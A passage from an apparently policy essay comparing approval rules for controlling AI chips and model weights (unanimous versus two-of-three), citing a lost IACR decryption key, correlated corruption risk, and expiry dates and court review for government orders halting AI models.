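A well-run body should be available far more than 90% of the time. But even if each body missed only one week in a hundred, Buterin's unanimous rule would stop the machines for about a week and a half each year, compared with one week in about 65 years under a two-of-three rule.

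If a key is divided so that every part is needed, losing one part makes it unusable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 election results in this way among three trustees. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to cancel the election, as *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. It then held a new vote and decided to require only two of the three parts in future, according to heise online's *WTF*. An international agency could lose a key just as these experts in cryptography did, and restarting the world's data centres would be much harder than rerunning an election.

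The right rule also depends on what the bodies are approving. For decrypting model weights, refusal is usually the safe answer, so requiring many approvals makes sense. For Buterin's chips, a refusal shuts down industrial AI everywhere. His unanimous rule lets one worried body stop the machines in an emergency, but one corrupt body could also stop them, or demand a favour for its signature. With the figures above, there is a 27.1% chance that at least one of the three bodies is corrupt.

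These figures also assume that each body is corrupted independently of the others, which may not be true of real bodies. Suppose that a tenth of each body's risk of corruption comes from something that affects all three, such as pressure from one powerful government. By the beta-factor formula, the chance of misuse then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1% under the unanimous rule, and from 2.8% to about 3.3% under the two-of-three rule. The unanimous rule is then about three times as safe against misuse as the two-of-three rule, instead of 28 times, and it still causes far more stoppages.

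### Expiry dates and court review

Laws can divide control in similar ways without special hardware. If a law gives a power an expiry date, the power lapses unless it is approved again, much as Buterin's machines need new signatures each week. The House of Commons was able to end press licensing in 1695 by refusing to renew it. A law with no expiry date would have to be repealed, and a president could veto the repeal.

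The default outcome is therefore important. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers an agreement that would end only once countries had created a joint AI project. If the terms required a certain country to join that project, the country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

A court's approval works like a second signature, but it often comes long after an official has acted. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and no judge examined them. A law could let officials halt a model at once but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. To keep the June controls past the 14th day, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence about Amazon's finding, in private if necessary. If 10% of officials' orders were abusive and judges confirmed 10% of those, 1% of all orders would be abusive and survive review. The real figure would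 probably be higher, because judges often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did during the war with Iran.

Expiry dates and court review mainly limit capture and seizure. They do not prevent theft, and court review could slightly increase the risk of leaks if more people had to see secret evidence.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also recommends a time limit for an international project, because the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to act as a world government. The draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The United States kept a similar promise in Intelsat's temporary agreement, and in 1973 new terms capped its share of the votes at 40%. But it was only giving up control of telephone satellites, and had expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. Forethought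 leaves open whether anyone could hold a country with a decisive lead in AI to such a promise.
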